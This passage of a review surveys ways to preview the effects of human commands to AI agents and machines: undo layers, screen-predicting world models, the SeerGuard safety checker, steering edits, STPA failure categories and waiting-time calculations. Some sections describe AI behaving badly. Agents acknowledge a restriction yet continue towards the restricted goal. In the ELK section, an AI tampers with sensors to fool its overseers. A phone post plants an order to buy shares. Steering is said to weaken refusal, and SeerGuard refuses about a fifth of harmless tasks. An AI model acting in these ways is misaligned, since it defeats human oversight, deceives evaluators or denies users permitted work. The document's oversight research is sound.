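*NaSh* (2025), a command line that takes requests in ordinary language, relies more on undoing changes than on previewing them. A conventional sandbox hides file changes from other programs until the user commits them, and after that the user can't revert them. NaSh keeps a reverse layer for each operation, so the user can inspect the real result and still undo it, or restore only some of the files, until they discard the layer. For files, this is about as good as a preview, as long as no other program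 or person has acted on the changes. Actions over the network have no reverse layer, so NaSh blocks them unless the user permits them.

No sandbox can reproduce everything an agent's actions might affect. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) separates reading, editing inside a sandbox, and full access, which includes network use, passwords, publishing software and destructive file operations. It calls for mandatory human approval at the full-access level because the consequences can extend beyond the sandbox. For example, a company could build a test mail server and let the agent send cancellation emails there. But it can't copy the clients who would read them, so it needs an environment model to predict their reactions.

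### Predicting the next screen

An agent can use a world model to preview its own actions when trying them in the real software would be too slow or too risky. In an example from *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a web agent about to click "Purchase" first uses a model to predict the resulting page, and changes its plan if that page shows an error or an unintended charge.

Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, built such a model for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. First, a vision-language model receives the current screenshot and a proposed action and describes in words what will change, such as a menu opening. An image-editing model then redraws the screenshot with that change. The researchers trained both stages on recordings of agents using the real programs, then refined the first stage with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate descriptions of suitable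 length.

In use, the agent proposes several actions, the world model draws the screen that would follow each, and the agent picks an action. For example, an agent that had to protect an Excel workbook with a password compared three possible clicks and chose "Protect Workbook". The table shows four agents' task scores in percent.

| Agent | No prediction | Predicted text | Predicted image | Text and image |
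|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0 | 41.0 | 41.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.6 | 42.8 | 44.2 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 46.3 | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 39.2 | 40.1 | 40.7 | 36.5 |

The predicted image helped every agent, but only by 0.6 to 2.9 points. Every agent did worse with both the image and the text than with the image alone, and two did worse than with no prediction. Guan and colleagues suggest that the text and image sometimes contradicted each other, or that their errors added up. A designer who plans to show people both a picture and a description should test whether people also do worse with both than with the picture alone.

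The predictions also lose information that matters for the next decision. GPT-4.1-mini chose the same next action from the predicted text as from the real screenshot in 56% of cases, and Gemini-2.0-Flash did so in 47%. An instruction usually leads to many actions, so a preview would have to feed each predicted screen back to the agent and repeat the process. Errors grow over these steps, as a later section explains.

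*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to stop phone agents from doing harm. It first screens the wording of each user instruction and rejects openly dangerous ones, such as "Factory reset my phone". If the instruction passes, the world model examines each action before the agent carries it out. The model describes in words the screen that would follow, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. An unsafe label ends the task automatically, without a person seeing the prediction and deciding whether to continue.

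The test used 150 risky and 100 harmless phone tasks. Yu and colleagues report a cost that combines two kinds of mistake:

cost = α × (share of risky tasks completed) + (1 − α) × (share of harmless tasks refused).

With α at 0.8, the cost fell from 0.347 to 0.135 for an agent based on Qwen3-VL. The paper gives the cost for several values of α, so readers can calculate the two shares, which are more informative.

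| Agent | Risky tasks completed, alone | Risky tasks completed, with SeerGuard | Harmless tasks refused, alone | Harmless tasks refused, with SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 13% | 1% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 16% | 0% | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% | 13% | 0% | 17% |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions, but it also refused around a fifth of the harmless tasks. A person who could see the predicted screen might overrule some of those refusals. They would need to treat the prediction with care, since the world model answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 83.2% for people. Each check took about 1.7 seconds, but the Qwen3-VL agent's average time per task fell slightly, from 3.49 to 3.35 minutes, because SeerGuard cut some tasks short.

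The study also shows why an instruction should be simulated and not just read. In 136 of the 150 risky tasks, the instruction looked harmless and the danger appeared only on the phone. For example, "Please check the latest post on PhotoNote" looks harmless, but the post contains an order to buy 100 shares. For the Qwen3-VL agent, screening only the instructions reduced the study's cost metric from 0.347 to 0.310, while checking only the actions reduced it to 0.141.

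Whether the predictions themselves produced the gain is less clear. Zhao and colleagues compared agents that received no predictions, agents that could consult them, and agents whose actions had to pass a check based on them. In the office tasks, the compulsory check improved compliance with safety rules for all four models tested, but used 6.3 times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, it raised the rate of confirmed safe success from 20% to 33% for one model and lowered it for the other three. Safety gains could persist even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, so some of the benefit may come from making an agent stop and reconsider. A trial of previews with people needs a similar control, in which some participants get a misleading preview or only a pause.

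### What would a different wording have done?

Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, simulate the person's own input. Their setting is a 5G mobile network. An operator types a request, a language model turns it into a configuration for a base station, the network returns measurements of speed and delay, and the model writes a report. After reading it, the operator may wonder what would have happened with a different request. The method answers in five steps:

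1. The operator edits the request, for example to ask for another way of sharing capacity among users.
2. The system recovers the random influences on the original run. It knows the language model's random numbers because it generated them, and a neural network estimates the radio and traffic conditions from the measurements.
3. The language model processes the new request with the old random numbers and produces a new configuration.
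4. A simulator runs this configuration under the estimated conditions.
5. The language model writes the report that the operator would have received.

The third step needs a way to reuse randomness when the probabilities have changed. For each possible next word, the system adds a random number to the logarithm of the word's probability, then picks the word with the highest total. Suppose the model gives "round-robin" a probability of 0.6 and "proportional-fair" 0.4, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are −0.31 and −0.02, so the system picks "proportional-fair". If a new wording shifts the probabilities slightly, to 0.65 and 0.35, the same random numbers still produce "proportional-fair". If it shifts them to 0.8 and 0.2, the totals become −0.02 and −0.71, and the system picks "round-robin" instead. The two runs therefore differ only where the new wording shifts the probabilities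 enough to change the choice. This is the language-model version of the paired runs that Buffalo and colleagues recommend.

The researchers tested the method on an emulated network, which could provide the true answer by repeating an episode under the same conditions. The simulator in step four was a simplified version of that network. In 100 test cases, another language model, GPT-4, chose which of three reports best matched the true one. It picked the new method's report in 92 cases, the report from a fresh run of the emulated network in 8, and the report from a simulation with fresh random conditions in none.

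The third option is the closest to a preview. The method that beat it had measurements from the occasion in question, which a preview can't have, so the result is less discouraging than it looks. A fairer test would be whether the outcomes the third option predicts for a request include what then happens.

Farzaneh and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee. The system can generate several possible reports, discard poor or repetitive ones, and stop when it has a good enough set. The researchers tune the rules for discarding and stopping on cases with known answers, using a technique called conformal calibration. If the user accepts a failure rate of, say, 10%, the set is guaranteed to contain at least one adequate report in at least 90% of cases. This guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. At these levels, a single candidate rule tested on 150 calibration cases would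 pass if it failed in no more than 8 of them. The standard is stricter when the researchers try many rules.

The guarantee applies only to requests and conditions like those in the calibration set. It also depends on knowing the true answers, which came from repeating episodes with identical randomness. This is possible in an emulator but not on a real network, where traffic never repeats exactly. An operator who receives a set of reports doesn't know which one is right. The report is meant for a person, unlike the predictions in the Computer-Using World Model and SeerGuard, but the study did not test whether it helps operators choose better requests.

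For a preview, the operator could compare the current and the proposed wording in paired runs of the simulator, under many possible future conditions.

### Leaving the consequences to a simulator

SimAct, a method Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *DynaDrive-Bench*, uses a program built for prediction. The agents in this study manage a user's driving day, deciding when to leave, which route to take, and where to park or charge. They work in LivingCity, which simulates traffic, crashes, car parks and chargers minute by minute. A day the agent leaves unfinished scores 0. Otherwise, the score starts at 100 and halves for every 10% of extra time and money compared with a reference plan made with full knowledge of the day.

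The simulator can repeat a day exactly, so the researchers could measure the effect of the agents' own decisions. They ran the day twice from each crash alert, once with the car staying on course and once with it taking the agent's detour, and compared arrival times. The detours of GPT-6 Sol, the best agent, saved time in 23 cases and lost time in another 23.

With SimAct, the agent proposes up to four plans. The simulator copies the current state into a forecast city that contains only what the agent could know, such as typical traffic and crashes it has already seen. It runs each plan to the end of the day and returns the lateness, waiting time, spending and remaining fuel or charge. It also recommends the cheapest plan that completes the day, but the agent may ignore this recommendation. The agent must simulate before it first acts and again whenever the day departs from the plan.

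Over 144 days, the average score of eight agents rose from 34.6 to 48.2, and each agent improved by 7.9 to 24.2 points. Days that failed only because the car came home without enough energy for the next day fell from 94 to 17. However, agents left home later, so GPT-6 Sol's on-time rate for fixed appointments dropped from 93% to 75%. The agents also read 1.7 to 3.3 times as many tokens.

Hu and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out where the gain came from. The table gives the scores of two agents.

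| Agent | No prediction | Agent predicts for itself | Simulator predicts | Simulator predicts and recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 29.6 | 24.1 | 32.2 | 37.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.5 | 34.0 | 41.2 | 44.3 |

DeepSeek performed worse with its own predictions, but both agents improved with the simulator's. This supports He and Lim's doubts about letting a language model predict its own future. Adding the recommendation raised scores by several more points, partly because it used the scoring formula, which the agents never saw. When the researchers ranked the plans without the formula's weights, just over half of the average gain remained. Forcing GPT-6 Sol to follow the recommendation cut its score from 50.7 to 40.6, because its own choice of departure time was better than the forecast's.

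The conditions favoured the method because the city used for forecasting follows the same rules as the city in which the agents were scored, and lacks only surprises such as unannounced closures. A simulator of a real city would also get ordinary traffic partly wrong.

SimAct simulates the agent's plans and returns the results only to the agent. With a modest change, it could also preview a user's instruction. If the user wants to add a supermarket stop at noon, the agent could draw up one plan with the stop and one without, and the simulator could show the user how each day ends. This would still be an open-loop preview of the agent, because the simulator plays out a fixed plan and doesn't call the agent again when something in the simulated day goes wrong.

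### Previewing an edit to the model

Someone with access to a model's internals can change its behaviour without giving it an instruction. Activations are the lists of numbers that a language model computes at each layer as it processes text. To steer a model, an engineer adds a vector to them:

h′ = h + α n v,

where h is the original activation, v is a direction associated with some behaviour, n adjusts for the typical size of activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. A common way to find v is to record the activations for text that shows the behaviour and for text that doesn't, and subtract one average from the other.

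The engineer can preview the edit by applying it to a copy of the model, running the edited and unedited copies on the same test inputs, and comparing the outputs. This harms nothing if the tools are switched off. But the test inputs have to cover much more than the behaviour that prompted the edit.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, helped establish what such a test should measure. They edited four small language models to bring up topics such as coffee or yoga in answers to 210 open-ended prompts. They measured how coherent the text remained and how often the topic appeared, which they called the intervention success rate. Stronger edits succeeded more often up to a point, and then the text broke down into repetition, in one case of the word "yoga". With the best methods, the topic appeared in about 50% to 60% of answers while the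 text stayed close to normal coherence. Asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success rate and coherence, so a preview of an edit should compare it with a plain instruction.

Simple ways of predicting the result without running the edited copy have failed. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how well steering worked and how clearly the activations of the two sets of examples were separated.

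Side effects are even harder to guess. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and scored the outputs on 67 behaviours. Steering towards one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours. Some effects ran in only one direction. In one model, steering towards thoroughness increased how often it admitted uncertainty, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two steering vectors can't capture this difference, because it is the same in both directions, and it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector with little similarity to the one for refusing harmful requests could still weaken refusal.

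Ong and colleagues' forecast uses only ordinary outputs from the unedited model. From these, they learn a map W, which estimates how a change at the edited layer carries through to a later layer, and a detector r for each behaviour. The predicted effect of vector v on a behaviour is the overlap between Wv and r. Among the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, while always guessing the more common direction was right in 50% to 58%. The forecast was worse at predicting the size of effects. An engineer could find the largest effects more accurately than the forecast did by knowing which behaviours tend to change under any edit.

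For a single edit, running the edited copy is a better preview than the forecast. Testing one edit on all 67 behaviours takes 1,920 outputs (96 prompts with 20 outputs each) and gives a measurement instead of a prediction. The forecast needed between 1,288 and 2,039 outputs per model, while measuring every combination took about 128,000. The forecast becomes useful when an engineer has dozens of candidate edits and wants to decide which to test first.

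A preview of an edit also has to use the model that will receive the edit. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors for particular tasks with other vectors of the same size. In a Llama model, the intended vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and the others had almost no effect or a negative one. In a Qwen model, three comparison vectors worked at least as well as the intended one. An engineer who tested only the intended vector on Qwen would have attributed the effect to its direction, although other directions produced the effect too. When the task stayed the same but the answer labels changed, the unedited models adapted but the effect of steering did not, so an edit that works on one set of test inputs may not work on a reworded task.

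All these tests score written text. An edit that makes an agent more concise might also make it skip a check before deleting a file, and no sample of written answers would reveal that. To preview the edit's effect, the engineer has to run the edited agent in a sandbox with its tools switched on and compare its actions with those of the unedited agent.

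## What must a preview show for a person to judge whether the control will work?

A simulation produces far more data than a person can read. One run of the warehouse simulation records where every robot, pallet and worker is at every second, so a preview has to show only the few facts that bear on the decision. A good way to find those facts is to list the ways a control input can fail and work out what a person would have to see to notice each one.

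Safety engineers already have a list of the ways a control action can be unsafe. It comes from system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for hazards in systems where a person or computer controls a process and receives feedback from it. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) identify four categories of unsafe control action, which they call "provably complete". Their main example is an aircraft with a computer that can apply the brakes automatically and that the crew can switch off. The table adds the closed aisle as another example.

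| Failure | The computer brakes | The crew switches the computer off | The operator closes aisle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | It doesn't brake after landing | The crew leaves it on although the brakes behave abnormally | The aisle stays open and a robot skids on the spill |
| Harmful | It brakes during a normal take-off | The crew switches it off while the brakes work normally and the aircraft needs its anti-skid function | The robot detours through the busy loading bay |
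| Badly timed | It brakes too late after touchdown | The crew switches it off before automatic braking has finished | The robot is already in the aisle |
| Too short or too long | It stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | Not applicable | The aisle reopens before the floor is dry |

One cell is empty because switching off happens in an instant. If the crew leaves the computer off too long, the handbook counts this as switching it on too late. The harmful category also includes the right action in the wrong amount or direction, such as braking on only one side, which turns the aircraft.

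Whether each of these actions is unsafe depends on the context. Braking, for example, is correct after landing but dangerous during take-off, so the handbook requires analysts to state the context of every unsafe action. A fixed label such as "closing an aisle is safe" therefore can't replace a simulation that starts from the current state.

A well-chosen command can also fail on its way to the machine or after it arrives. In the handbook's examples, a wiring error keeps the brake command from reaching the brakes, an earlier command has put the brakes into a mode that bypasses the computer, or the brakes work but the wheels slide on a wet runway.

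### Seven things to show

These failures suggest seven items for a preview.

- *Whether the agent receives and follows the input.* A robot deep among metal shelves may lose its radio link and carry on with the old map. A language-model agent may receive a command and not be bound by it. In *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) found that agents may acknowledge a restriction and still continue towards the restricted goal. The preview has to show what the agent does after the command, since its reply proves little.
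- *What the agent does instead.* A ban removes one option, and the agent's next choice may be worse. An assistant that may no longer email clients might post the same news on a public page.
- *When the effect begins and ends.* A closure that takes 30 seconds to reach a robot is too late for one that will enter the aisle in 10. If the closure expires after 15 minutes and the floor needs 20 to dry, the preview should show the robot driving back onto a wet floor.
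- *Side effects.* Closing aisle 4 may send six robots past the charging station at once, so that a seventh with a low battery can't get in.
- *What the person can undo.* Reopening the aisle takes a second, but it doesn't bring back a lorry that has left without its order.
- *The baseline.* A missing input does its damage in the run where nobody intervenes, so the preview has to include that run. It also prevents false blame. Two orders may leave late after a closure, although both would have been late anyway.
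- *The uncertainty.* An average delay of four minutes could mean that every order leaves four minutes late, or that one in twenty leaves 80 minutes late.

Timing may be the hardest item to get right. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to systems that contain AI. They expect errors of timing and duration to be particularly hard to overcome, because AI can work at a different speed from the people who control it. If an agent changes ten files a second and a person needs three seconds to press stop, the preview should count the 30 more files that will change in the meantime.

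A preview should show when an intervention ends as well as when it starts. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, defines an intervention as a temporary change, after which the automated system takes over again. For example, a driver might halt an automatic parking manoeuvre until a group of small children has passed. Herrmann requires that users can tell when the automation has resumed, so that they don't forget to switch back or wrongly believe they already have. A preview can meet this requirement in advance by marking on a timeline when the automation will resume.

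Almost anything could count as a side effect, so the program needs a list of what to check for. STPA begins by listing losses and the hazards that lead to them, and a preview can check every simulated run against that list. If an operator sees a bad outcome that matches nothing on the list, they have probably found a missing hazard and can add it.

The computer can simulate reversing the closure to find out what the operator can undo. In one set of runs, it closes the aisle, reopens it after five minutes, and compares the outcomes with the baseline. Any difference that remains is damage that reopening the aisle doesn't repair. By repeating this with later reopenings, the computer can also find the last moment when the operator can reverse the closure with little lasting damage.

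STPA is a worst-case method, so it can't be used to decide how a preview should present uncertainty. Leveson and Thomas list an unsafe action even if a safeguard would usually prevent the accident, and they don't estimate how likely the accident is. This is sensible for a designer, who has months to remove the hazard, but an operator choosing between two imperfect options also needs the probabilities. A preview should therefore show both how often each outcome occurs and what happens in the worst runs.

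### When the predicted picture looks right

All seven items assume that the preview can report what actually happens in the simulated future. A hand-written warehouse simulator can do this because it stores every pallet's position where a program can look it up. But a learned world model may predict only what a camera or a screen will show. Suppose a manager asks an agent for a free Thursday, and the preview shows an empty calendar. That picture is accurate whether the agent cancelled the meetings or moved them to a second calendar that isn't on display.

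*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines this problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. An AI system protects a diamond by operating the building's machinery. A learned predictor takes recent camera pictures and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve. The predictor simulates the AI's actions rather than a person's input, but any preview made of predicted pictures has the same problem.

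Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and people would approve it because the predicted video still shows a diamond on its pedestal. To predict what a tampered camera would show, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a model to report such information when the video doesn't show it.

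One proposed reply is to install more sensors. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but don't want to depend on it, because a capable enough system might find plans that make all the sensors give misleading readings at once. The person who receives the extra data may also be unable to interpret it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its laser measurements to a human supervisor. The supervisor has the same data as the drone but can't make out the shapes of objects from it.

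Another reply is to ask the predictor questions. Engineers could add a second output to it, called a reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

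- A *direct translator* reads the answer from the predictor's own representation of the room.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video.

The two agree wherever people judge correctly, but disagree when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when the answer matters most. If the people who label the training scenes make mistakes, the human simulator even scores better, because it reproduces those mistakes.

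Christiano and colleagues then propose one remedy after another and look for a case that defeats each. The table gives six of them.

| Remedy | Reason for hope | Case that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool observers and labels the scenes | The labels cover tampering that observers miss | A reporter that reasons very well with human concepts matches these labels too, but misses tricks based on physics that no person understands |
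| AI assistants teach people more about the world | People can then label harder scenes | Teaching people everything the predictor has learned may take far more computation than training the predictor did |
| Penalise complicated reporters | A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a huge, unfamiliar predictor may be more complicated still |
| Penalise slow reporters | A translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Imitating a person may be quick if the training questions are easy |
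| Penalise reporters that rely on the finished video | A translator can answer before the predictor gets that far | A reporter may establish early on that people will notice nothing, and answer "safe" for that reason |
| Penalise answers that are inconsistent between similar scenes | A human simulator reports tampering only where people can see it | A bad reporter can learn to keep its answers consistent |

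The standard is severe because a single conceivable case, however unlikely, counts against a remedy. A remedy that fails this standard could still work on the systems people actually build. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues saw little reason to think the problem unsolvable and hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022.

Friedl and colleagues have since proved that one broad class of remedies can't guarantee an honest model. In this class, feedback depends only on the model's behaviour, and the training method doesn't favour any of the capable models that score equally well. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make one in some situation outside the training data, training may still produce a model that predicts the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern a model can learn, every fully capable model will predict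 the verdict and none will be honest.

The theorem doesn't show how often training would go wrong in practice. It also doesn't rule out methods that inspect a model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a source of feedback. It assumes that people and the model divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't address a difficulty that Christiano and colleagues considered central. A predictor that represents the vault very differently from the way people do may have nothing that clearly corresponds to "the diamond".

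*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it the quality each time, and then having it answer in use as if for an ideal evaluator. The paper cites Burns and colleagues, who recovered information about what is true from directions in models' activations. This suggests that models often have the knowledge they need. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so by the reasoning of Friedl and colleagues, good answers at the trained levels can't guarantee honest ones at the ideal level. Nobody has yet shown how to ensure that a model reports what it represents.

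A preview can avoid part of the problem by reading facts directly. In a sandbox, a program can check the calendar's database to see whether the Thursday meetings still exist, instead of relying on a picture of the screen. If only a predicted picture is available, the preview should list the facts a person can't determine from it.

### What does "as intended" mean?

An honest report of the simulated future doesn't establish that it is the future the person wanted. Philosophers who write about meaningful human control ask when a machine's behaviour responds to human reasons. In their terms, a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behaviour.

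Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, use Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between near and distant reasons. A near reason, such as the intention to brake now, concerns one action at one moment. A distant reason, such as the plan to arrive home safely, covers the whole journey. A self-driving car can slow, merge and give way whenever it should but still go against its passenger's plan by prioritizing a quick journey over a safe one.

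Baum and colleagues describe an agent that handles a professor's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar name. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor cares about teaching and would never have approved this pattern, but it isn't visible in any single refusal. If the professor previews the instruction "keep my mornings free", a simulation of one request will look fine. The problem appears only if the simulation covers a week and counts refusals by type of person.

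A preview should therefore show both whether the agent does what the command says and whether the outcome serves the command's purpose. A robot that leaves aisle 4 for the loading bay carries out the command but defeats its purpose. An agent can also serve the purpose by disobeying the command. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from obedience, and point out that pilots may disobey air traffic control when the safety of the flight requires it. A preview that measured only compliance would show such a refusal as a failure.

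Someone has to state the distant reasons in a form that a program can measure, such as the share of students among those refused. Baum and colleagues ask for only a partial statement at first, which people revise as they see how the agent behaves. A pair of simulations can then test whether the agent tracks the stated reasons. The professor adds the sentence "students come first" to one copy of the instructions and leaves it out of the other. If the simulated refusals are the same in both, the sentence has no effect on the agent.

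People's wishes aren't always a good standard either. Baum and colleagues follow the philosopher Veluwenkamp, who argues that a system under meaningful control should respond to reasons that count in favour of an action, not just to whatever motivates the person in charge. For example, an operator may close an aisle just to have a quieter shift, and the preview can correctly show that the shift will be quieter, but that doesn't make it right to close the aisle.

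### How long is a preview worth waiting for?

A preview takes time to run and to read, and the situation may get worse meanwhile. Suppose an input gains 10 points if it works and loses 20 if it fails, and that inputs of this kind work 70% of the time. Applying it at once is worth, on average,

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

Now suppose that a preview flags 80% of the inputs that would fail, but also 10% of those that would work, and that the operator drops every flagged input, for a result of 0. The average becomes

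0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 5.1.

The preview avoids 4.8 points of losses but gives up 0.7 points of gains, so it adds 4.1 points overall. If each second of delay takes away 0.5 points, the preview is worth waiting up to about 8 seconds for.

In general, let p be the chance that the input works, G the gain, L the loss, d the share of failures that the preview catches, r the share of successes that it wrongly flags, and c the cost of each second. As long as acting at once is better than doing nothing, the longest wait worth accepting is

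[(1 − p) d L − p r G] / c.

A perfect preview would raise the average to 7 points, since the operator would never apply an input that fails. That is 6 more than acting at once, so even a perfect preview isn't worth more than 12 seconds here. This limits how much extra computing time a designer should use to improve accuracy. A more detailed simulation that takes 10 seconds and wrongly flags as many successes as before would have to catch more than 95% of failures just to match acting at once, and even more to beat the quick preview.

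By this calculation, an emergency stop should not wait for a preview, for two reasons. First, delay does too much harm. If a forklift is about to hit somebody and each second of delay loses 20 points, the preview is worth waiting for only if it takes less than 0.2 seconds, which is too short for anyone to read a screen. Second, stops usually work. If a stop fails only 2% of the time, pressing it at once is worth 9.4 points. Following the preview is worth 8.7, even if the result appears instantly, because it would prevent more good stops than bad ones. With these error rates, a preview helps only when inputs fail more than about 6% of the time. The operator should stop the machine first and use the preview to decide how to restart it.

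Stopping can be dangerous, as when a driverless car halts in the fast lane of a motorway. There is no time to prepare a preview once someone needs to stop the machine, so it has to be ready beforehand. Engineers can simulate stops from thousands of situations during design. The machine can also keep simulating an immediate stop in the background and displaying the latest result, so the preview causes almost no delay.

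For less urgent inputs, the operator may be able to reduce the loss from waiting by pausing the agent. A robot standing in a wide corridor blocks nobody, and a coding agent can usually stop between two steps without harm. If pausing cuts the loss from 0.5 to 0.05 points a second, the operator has about 80 seconds to run and read the preview. But pausing is also a control input, so its effects need to be known and mild.

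### Deciding before the moment comes

People can also do some of the deciding in advance. Baum and colleagues argue that a person who reviews every action of an agent gives up the benefit of its autonomy, while a person who reviews only overall patterns may see the harm after it has happened. They propose "anticipatory" oversight, in which the person sets out four things before the agent starts:

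- the purposes it should pursue and their order of priority;
- what it may and may not do;
- the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case;
- the conditions under which it has to hand a decision back.

The limits for the professor's assistant might be that it schedules meetings but never forwards unpublished manuscripts, treats students' requests as important, and asks before refusing the same student twice. The professor can try a draft of these limits on simulated agent behaviour before putting it into use. This previews a human's control input at a time when waiting does no harm.

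Old records can sometimes replace the simulation. Herrmann describes a plant where an AI system recommends replacing a pump if its pressure fluctuates too much. An operator who finds the system too sensitive can raise the threshold and check old cases to see whether it would still have given the warnings that proved correct. This check works because the pressure before each warning would have been the same under any threshold. It wouldn't work for an agent that plans around its limits, because a different limit would have changed the records.

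Limits set in advance can't cover situations that nobody foresaw. Baum and colleagues accept this and describe a cycle in which the person sets limits, lets the agent work, inspects what it did and revises the limits. Their argument is philosophical, and they report no trial. A live preview is still useful when the agent hands a decision back, because the person then faces a particular case with little preparation.

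An operator can also do without a forecast and correct errors as they appear. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, point out that engineers learned to govern jet engines and chemical reactors without fully predicting their behaviour, by measuring a few important quantities and continually correcting them. A warehouse operator could likewise close the aisle, count near misses for ten minutes, and reopen it if the number rises. This often takes less work than a preview when mistakes are small and reversible, but it doesn't help when the first mistake can't be undone, such as a collision or a sent email.

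Finally, people can learn the agent's weaknesses beforehand. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) studies a person who can take over from an agent for a fixed number of steps, with a fixed penalty each time. The person must take over often enough to prevent avoidable mistakes, but not so often that the agent becomes pointless. Before the work begins, the person watches a few recordings of the agent in different situations.

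The difficulty is choosing which recordings to show. Menkes and colleagues tested a method in which a program trains a simple model to imitate the agent from a candidate set of recordings, then measures how well the model predicts the agent's actions in situations outside the set. A high score suggests that the set would help a person understand the agent's behaviour well. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the program repeatedly combines parts of the highest-scoring sets.

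The test agent drove a simulated car on a four-lane motorway, handling three lanes well. In the leftmost lane, it followed a crude policy built around a single action, either speeding up or slowing down. Participants watched five recordings, then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. Five of the ten pairs had a correct answer. Among 160 participants, those who saw a high-scoring set of recordings chose correctly more often than those who saw a low-scoring set (p = 0.02).

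This is modest evidence that well-chosen examples teach people when to step in. The study compared good sets of recordings with poor ones but didn't test a group that saw no recordings. Participants also chose between two paused scenes, which is easier than watching a moving car. In an earlier pilot, participants paid too much attention to crashes, and if the recordings contained collisions, they tended to associate the agent with collisions regardless of its speed or lane changes.

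The recordings show only the agent's own behaviour, so they can teach a driver to distrust the left lane, but not what will happen if the driver grabs the wheel there at high speed. A preview can show this, but only once somebody has thought of taking over. The two methods therefore complement each other, although each makes the other less valuable. Suppose that training raises the share of inputs that work in the earlier calculation from 70% to 90%. Acting at once is then worth 7 points, more than an untrained operator achieves even with an instant preview. Adding such a preview raises the trained operator's score to 7.7, so the trained operator should wait no more than 1.4 seconds for a preview.

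## When does a preview mislead?

The waiting-time calculation in the last section assumed the preview's error rates were known. They depend on what goes into the rollout: the present state s, the environment model f, the policy π and the control input u. Any of these can be wrong, and each needs its own check.

### Four sources of error

If the warehouse map still shows a pallet that somebody moved an hour ago, the preview starts from a misread state, and every simulated route around the pallet is wrong even if both models are perfect. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which language models had to predict whether a system would allow a request. The answer depended on a number that the system had set or changed 49 times over 720 turns without ever displaying it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct value, 89, and predicted that the system would allow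 the request. Grok 4.6 arrived at 262, applied every rule correctly to that number and predicted a refusal, so checking only its use of the rules would not have revealed the mistake. Comparing the copy with an independent measurement before running it, such as a camera image of the pallets, can reveal a misread state.

The environment model can also be wrong when the starting state is right. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that predict the next phone screen tend to redraw the current one, especially when the real change is large. In a preview, this error would make an intervention look harmless, because the run with the input would look like the run without it. *EnvSimBench* (2026) reports that language models used as simulators also invent changes, contradict themselves within one response, and lose track of earlier changes.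 A developer can check the model against recorded situations whose outcomes are known, scoring the cases with large changes separately. The developer can also vary only the action to see whether the forecast responds. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts this sensitivity to interventions among the abilities that set world models apart from generic predictors.

The simulated agent may differ from the real one because it runs outdated software or lacks the memory the real agent has built up. To check this, an engineer can run the simulated agent without any control input and compare its behaviour with the real agent's over the same period. If the two behave differently, the preview of how the agent will respond to a command is unreliable.

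Finally, the program may wrongly encode what the operator intends. An operator who says "close aisle 4" may mean only the stretch between the spill and the far end, while the program encodes a closure of the whole aisle. The preview then accurately simulates a command the operator doesn't want to give. The program should generate a single command, simulate it, and send that same command once the operator approves. This doesn't catch a misunderstanding of the operator's words, so the screen should also draw the closure on the map.

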